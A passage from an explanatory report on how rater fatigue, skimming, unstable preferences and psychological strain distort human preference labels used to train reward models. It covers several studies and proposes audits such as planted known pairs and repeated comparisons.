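The experts labelled and explained just 120 remarks between them, and the resulting codebook beat the one they had spent six months on. But they did this three-hour exercise after those six months, so it drew on what they had already learned. The study also covers only one project and two experts, and its accuracy figures measure how well models sort remarks, not how well a reward model scores answers.

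The result still suggests that experts should explain their judgments on hard cases instead of correcting rules that a model has drafted. One explanation can also improve the labels for many cases instead of settling just one. HealthBench, a set of health questions from OpenAI, already divides the work in a similar way. Physicians write the criteria for a good answer, and a language model checks whether an answer meets them. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) rechecked 3,000 of these judgments and found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly better than physicians agreed with one another (0.707 against 0.681, on a measure where 1 is perfect).

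How a developer should handle a contested case depends on why the experts disagree. If one has overlooked a drug interaction, another expert or a reference book can settle the question. If they disagree about how cautious a chat model should be, collecting more labels will only measure the split more precisely, and the developer has to choose a rule or a panel to follow. Jafari and colleagues suggest that the model should meanwhile behave more cautiously on such subjects or pass the conversation to a person.

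Disagreement between models also can't reveal mistakes they all make, just as the majority vote hid the lay raters' mistake about medicines. A developer can look for these shared mistakes by asking experts to check a small random sample of the cases on which the models agreed.

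## How fatigue, inattention and unstable preferences change the labels

None of the three psychiatrists scored an answer twice, so we can't tell how often they would have disagreed with themselves. Most raters whose labels train reward models also see each pair only once, and the developer takes that one choice as their view.

Suppose three raters all pick the worse of two answers. One has been comparing answers for six hours and can no longer follow a long argument. Another read only the first line of each answer before choosing. The third read both closely but has no settled view on the subject and would choose differently tomorrow. Their labels look the same in the dataset. Rest would help the tired rater and supervision might help the careless one, but the undecided rater has no firmer opinion to give.

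### What researchers have measured about fatigue

The most detailed record of labels changing over a long job comes from sentiment labeling, a simpler task than judging a chat model's answers. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) describes three students who labeled about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, in seven batches of about 500. They labeled the tweets mostly as positive, negative or neutral. Agreement among them, measured by kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, with the steepest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, between the fourth and fifth.

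The average run of identical labels also grew, from 1.4–1.5 tweets during training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, though only two of the three students showed a consistent increase. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as a drift towards labelling without thinking. They doubt that the material explains the decline, because longer tweets were no harder to agree on.

But longer runs are weak evidence of fatigue. If a student uses label $k$ a share $p_k$ of the time and the tweets come in random order, the average run has length

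$$\frac{1}{1-\sum_k p_k^2}$$

In the finished dataset, about 15% of tweets are labeled positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, which gives an average run of 1.6 identical labels. A student who started labeling 60% of tweets neutral and 30% negative would average about 1.85, even if she read every word.

The students' agreement depended most on how much time passed between their labels for the same tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. By the final batch the average gap was over 20 days, and the later batches coincided with university deadlines. The students couldn't see each other's labels, but when they labelled a tweet within the same minute, they may well have been sitting together. If so, some of the early agreement could have come from conversation, and agreement would have fallen when they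 stopped meeting, even if they stayed alert.

Henley and Piorkowski (2024), in *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data*, write that people show signs of fatigue after an hour of labelling. They make this remark once, in the conclusion of a paper about a new interface for labelling chatbot conversations, and give no data for it. Their ten participants labelled for only 50 minutes, 25 with the new interface and 25 with a spreadsheet, and each completed more labels in the second 25 minutes than in the first.

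Even fewer measurements exist for preference labels. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists fatigue and the order of questions among the risks, but draws mainly on research into recommender systems. In *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, Du (2025) reports figures from fifteen professional raters, who compared pairs of answers in three groups of five. One group had to pick a winner, and another used a five-point scale. The third set sliders for how much they supported and opposed each answer, and the interface counted the remainder as hesitation. Du reports that quality fell by 0.08 an hour with forced choices, 0.06 with the scale and 0.03 with the sliders.

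These numbers are hard to interpret because Du doesn't define the quality that was falling. If it runs from 0 to 1, a rater making forced choices would lose 0.64 of it in an eight-hour day, which seems far too much. With five people in a group, one unusually tired rater could also account for much of the difference between methods. The figures are compatible with the common-sense view that long sessions make labels worse, but a developer can't use them to decide how long a session should be.

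### Why it matters how a tired rater goes wrong

Tired raters might fall back on a shortcut, such as choosing the longer answer. This is only a hypothesis, but it is plausible because a rater can see which answer is longer without reading either, and the lawyers in JudgmentBench favoured longer answers even though they had not worked a long shift. But a tired rater might also resent the longer answer and choose the shorter one because she can finish it.

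If tired raters merely guess, they add random error, and the better answer stays ahead. If they share a shortcut, enough of them can put the worse answer ahead. Suppose one answer is short and good and the other is long and poor. Fresh raters choose the short one 75% of the time, and tired raters who go by length choose it 30% of the time. (These figures are invented.) When a share $f$ of the labels comes from tired raters, the short answer wins

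$$0.75\,(1-f) + 0.30\,f$$

of them. That is 57% when tired raters supply 40% of the labels, and 48% when they supply 60%.

| Labels from tired raters | Better answer's share if they guess | Better answer's share if they go by length | How often the trained model gives it, if they go by length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 75% | 75% | over 99.9% |
| 40% | 65% | 57% | 94% |
| 60% | 60% | 48% | 31% |

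The last column assumes that the model gave both answers equally often before training and that training reaches the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.1$. The labels change by only 9 points between the last two rows, but the trained model switches from nearly always giving the better answer to usually giving the worse one.

A developer could look for the length shortcut in its existing labels by applying Chatbot Arena's length correction separately to each hour of its raters' shifts. If fatigue makes raters rely more on length, the effect of length should grow as the shift goes on. The test would be fair only if raters received the same mix of pairs late in a shift as early.

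### Strain that many raters share

The calculation for tired raters is one case of a more general argument. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider any lasting change in a rater's condition, and are mainly concerned with distress. If raters normally prefer an answer with probability $p_0$, and a share $f$ of labels comes from people whose condition changes that probability by $\delta$, the share of labels for the answer becomes

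$$p_0 + f\,\delta$$

Collecting more labels doesn't shrink the second term. This holds even if the raters don't influence each other, as long as the change pushes them in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk think such a shared change could happen because developers often hire raters through a few outside companies, where people may share schedules, pay, software and exposure to disturbing material.

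A developer who ignores the correlation between raters' labels will also be too sure of its result. Suppose 1,000 raters give one label each and work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between labels within each group. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that these labels carry as much information as about 48 independent ones. If raters are evenly split between two options, the standard error is then about 7 percentage points, but the developer would report 1.6.

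To show the effect on training, they suppose that 20% of labels come from raters under strain and that strain moves those raters' choices by 15 percentage points towards one answer. An even split then becomes 53 to 47, which gives a score gap of about 0.12. At $\beta = 0.1$, that gap multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by 3.3, so a model that had given both answers equally often would give that one about 77% of the time. They stress that these values are illustrative.

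Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect people under sustained distress to favour answers that acknowledge feelings at once, validate them without conditions and put off practical suggestions. In their view, raters partly judge an answer by how it makes them feel, and distressed people look for closeness and safety. Unlike a preference for sycophantic answers, this preference would come from the rater's own need for comfort and wouldn't depend on what the user believes. They don't predict a preference for longer answers.

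The public evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators, who screen violent and abusive material, rather than from people who compare chat models' answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that the strain could also affect preference labels, because the same workers may move between the two jobs or because preference work may itself include conversations about suicide and abuse. They don't know how often either happens, and the effect on labels remains a hypothesis.

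They propose an audit instead. Researchers would give a chat model 200 prompts, 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety cases. They would then measure how early and how strongly its answers validate the user, and how soon they turn to advice. Strain on raters should have affected mainly the answers to emotional prompts, while ordinary training for a pleasant tone should have made all the answers warmer by about the same amount. But strained raters might not be the cause of such a pattern, because a company that deliberately made its model more comforting to people in distress would get much the same result. The planned pilot would use three training stages of Tulu 3, an openly available model. It would test only whether the measurements work, not what caused any pattern in the results.

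The strongest test of this hypothesis requires the developer's own records. The hypothesis would gain considerable support if raters chose validating responses more often as they spent more hours on distressing material, and the mix of prompts and rules didn't explain the increase, but it would lose support if their choices stayed stable. Developers usually check a reward model against labels it hasn't seen, which would miss the problem if the same workforce supplied those labels.

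### Raters who don't finish reading

Raters can be inattentive without being tired. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) tracked what raters read by blurring all the text on the screen and having them uncover it by moving the mouse. Each of the 300 people recruited online judged ten pairs of responses from Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness data, and three people judged each pair.

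Raters rarely ignored the text altogether, uncovering less than a tenth of the words in only 1.9% of cases. They skipped few words at the start of an answer but more as it went on, especially in the answer they rejected. De Langis and colleagues suspect that raters spot the weaker answer early and stop reading it. A rater may also reject an answer because she never reached its best part.

Raters who agreed with each other read 58% of the words, and those who disagreed read 57%. De Langis and colleagues infer that skimming doesn't necessarily harm the labels, but agreement can't establish that. If an answer's only warning about mixing ibuprofen with naproxen is in the last sentence, two raters who stop halfway will both miss it and agree. The answers were also short, at about 140 words on average, and longer ones leave more room for errors that no rater reaches.

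Rereading was a better sign, since raters who agreed with each other had reread more often. In 54% of cases, raters went back to something they had already left, most often the answer they ended up choosing. Raters who disagreed read more slowly and went back and forth between the two answers more often. A developer that discarded slow labels as poor work might therefore lose labels from people who were struggling with a close call.

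Reading traces help catch raters who click without reading, but they don't otherwise give the developer a simple score for attention. Collecting them also slows raters down, as some pilot participants complained. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking a question about the latter part of an answer as a cheaper alternative. Their experiment provides no evidence about fatigue, because nobody judged more than ten pairs.

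### Careful raters who contradict themselves

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost random answers when a survey asked them the same political question months apart. They seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway. Other people form an opinion on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for both kinds of answer in two datasets: PRISM, where people scored chat models' answers from 0 to 100, and PluriHarms, where people scored how harmful a request to a model was. Ghafouri and colleagues paired similar items that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points.

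| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs of similar items scored by one person | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (20%) | 240 (36%) |
| Inconsistent share for the median rater | 56% | 37% |

Some of the people counted in these rates had good reason to change their score. In 70 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, the prompts matched but the answers were not identical. In 392 of the 673 PluriHarms comparisons, Ghafouri and colleagues considered one request more harmful than the other. They considered the requests in the other 281 equivalent, yet a rater's two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of those comparisons and by more than 30 in 17%. These rates are still high, but they come from only three pairs of requests. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another that asked for much the same thing in different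 words.

The best evidence of instability is the 44 cases in PRISM where a person twice scored the same model's identical answer to the same prompt, and the scores differed by 15 to 90 points. Ghafouri and colleagues read and sorted these cases.

They judged that in 25 cases the rater had no real preference. One person, for example, scored a polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In 14 cases the rater seemed to have formed a view on the spot. One rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, and such an answer could seem balanced one day and evasive the next. In four cases the rater seemed confused or inattentive, as when someone scored a reply that only repeated the user's message at 47 one time and 1 the other. In the last case, the rater seemed to have a real but unsettled view about whether a chat model should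 agree with a political statement.

Ghafouri and colleagues chose all 44 cases because the scores differed, so we can't tell from them how often people contradict themselves on an exact repeat. Scores out of 100 may also exaggerate the problem, because a rater in a stricter mood may lower every score but still prefer the same answer in each pair. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete answers is sometimes easier, and that many such choices probably rest on stable preferences. Du had raters repeat a tenth of their comparisons after a week and reports a consistency of 0.73 for forced choices, though with the same small groups as before.

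An unstable preference can still be useful. A rater who would choose answer A on three days out of four has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley–Terry model can represent accurately. It also matters little which of two polite greetings a rater happens to favour. Unstable preferences become a problem when something irrelevant pushes undecided raters in the same direction. For example, if the instructions have just warned raters against evasive answers, many may mark down the neutral answer about Kanye West, and the reward model will learn a preference that the instructions created.

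### The harm verdicts that flip

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that rater inconsistency in PluriHarms shifts the labels in one direction. They split raters at the median for consistency and found that the more consistent half gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. When they removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests. Filtering the labels this way would therefore noticeably change the standard used to train a model to refuse harmful requests.

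The abstract describes the 13 points as the effect of filtering, but in the body of the paper they are the gap between the two groups. If the groups are the same size and score the same requests, dropping the group with the lower average raises the overall average by only about half the gap.

Random error could produce much of this apparent leniency. Suppose dangerous requests deserve a 90, and a careless rater scores 30% of them at random between 0 and 100 and the rest correctly. Her average is $0.7 \times 90 + 0.3 \times 50 = 78$, although she is no more tolerant of danger than other raters. Very harmful requests deserve scores near the top of the scale, so random errors can lower their scores much more than raise them. If most of the requests were quite harmful, inconsistent raters would look lenient for this reason alone.

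The filter also favours people who use the top of the scale. Someone who gives every request a 100 is perfectly consistent, even if half of the requests are harmless. So the 18.6% is evidence that the verdicts depend on whose labels the developer keeps, but not that the filtered verdicts are better. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency improves reward models.

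They also tried to predict which raters would be inconsistent, but demographics, politics, psychology and behaviour explained almost none of the inconsistency. It persisted among people who had passed attention checks. A developer can't screen such raters out at recruitment, so it has to measure raters' consistency while they work.

### What a developer can do about it

The most direct check on tired and careless raters is to give them pairs of answers where the better one is already known. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly proposes planting known errors in AI agents' work to see whether the people supervising the agents catch them. A developer collecting labels would mix known pairs into the work throughout each shift. Some pairs should set a good short answer against a bad long one, because a rater who always picks the longer answer would otherwise pass.

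It takes many such pairs to judge one rater. If she gets 70% of 20 known pairs right, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, so her true rate might be 80%. But 100 raters who each see two known pairs an hour produce 200 results an hour. At an 80% success rate, the standard error for each hour is then about 3 points, which is small enough to show whether raters as a group are much worse by the fifth hour.

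Questions of taste have no known answers to check a rater against, but the developer can show her the same pair again, ideally days later and with the answers in the opposite order. Fatigue is the likelier cause if she contradicts herself only late in the day, but shorter shifts won't help if she does so when she is fresh both times. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small subset, since repeating everything would cost too much. Repeats won't reveal a rater who always judges by length, or one who consistently takes "helpful" to mean comforting when the developer meant informative.

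Shorter sessions are the obvious remedy for fatigue, but none of the studies described here tested whether they improve the labels. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend that everyone finish a batch within a set period, which would probably raise agreement. But if all the raters judge a pair at the end of the same long day, they may agree because they are all using the same shortcut. Giving each pair to some raters early in their shifts and to others late would lower agreement, but it would let the developer see how tiredness affects the labels.

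With an "unsure" option, undecided raters don't have to invent a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding "I don't know" dramatically changed the pattern of answers. The developer then has to decide how the reward model should use the unsure labels. Suppose 40 raters choose answer A, 20 choose B and 40 are unsure. If the developer drops the unsure labels, A has 67% of the remaining votes and leads by 0.69 points. If the developer counts each unsure label as half a vote for each answer, A has 60% and leads by 0.41. Splitting the votes is probably better when unsure raters find the answers equally good, and dropping them is probably better when those raters don't know the subject. A careless rater can also click "unsure" on everything, so the option works best alongside known pairs.

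Du's sliders recorded hesitation in finer detail. Raters who used them were faster than those making forced choices (38 seconds a pair against 45) and more consistent after a week (0.84 against 0.73). A preference model trained on their labels was right 78.9% of the time on held-out tests, compared with 74.2% for forced choices. Developers need this kind of evidence because it measures how the labels affect the trained model. But the experiment has the weaknesses already described, and sliders differ from forced choices in more ways than letting raters express hesitation, so another team would have to repeat it before anyone relied on the results.

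Pay and working conditions also affect the labels. Raters paid per pair have a reason to hurry, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends dropping output targets that discourage scrutiny, rewarding careful oversight and organising shifts so that people can rest. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add fair pay, psychological support and limits on exposure to distressing material, which they say would improve both the data and the raters' lives. Improving the raters' lives is reason enough to make these changes. The students who labelled the Setswana tweets were paid by the hour and their agreement still fell, so removing the incentive to rush is not always enough to improve the data.

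A developer could measure how much fatigue harms a reward model by giving the same pairs to raters in the first and last hours of their shifts, training a model on each set of labels, and comparing the two models on questions with known answers. To test a filter for inconsistent raters, the developer should compare the filtered dataset with one that has had the same number of labels removed at random, since losing data also affects the model. Both tests require a record of who made each label and when. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, preference datasets often include the time of a label but identify the rater less reliably.
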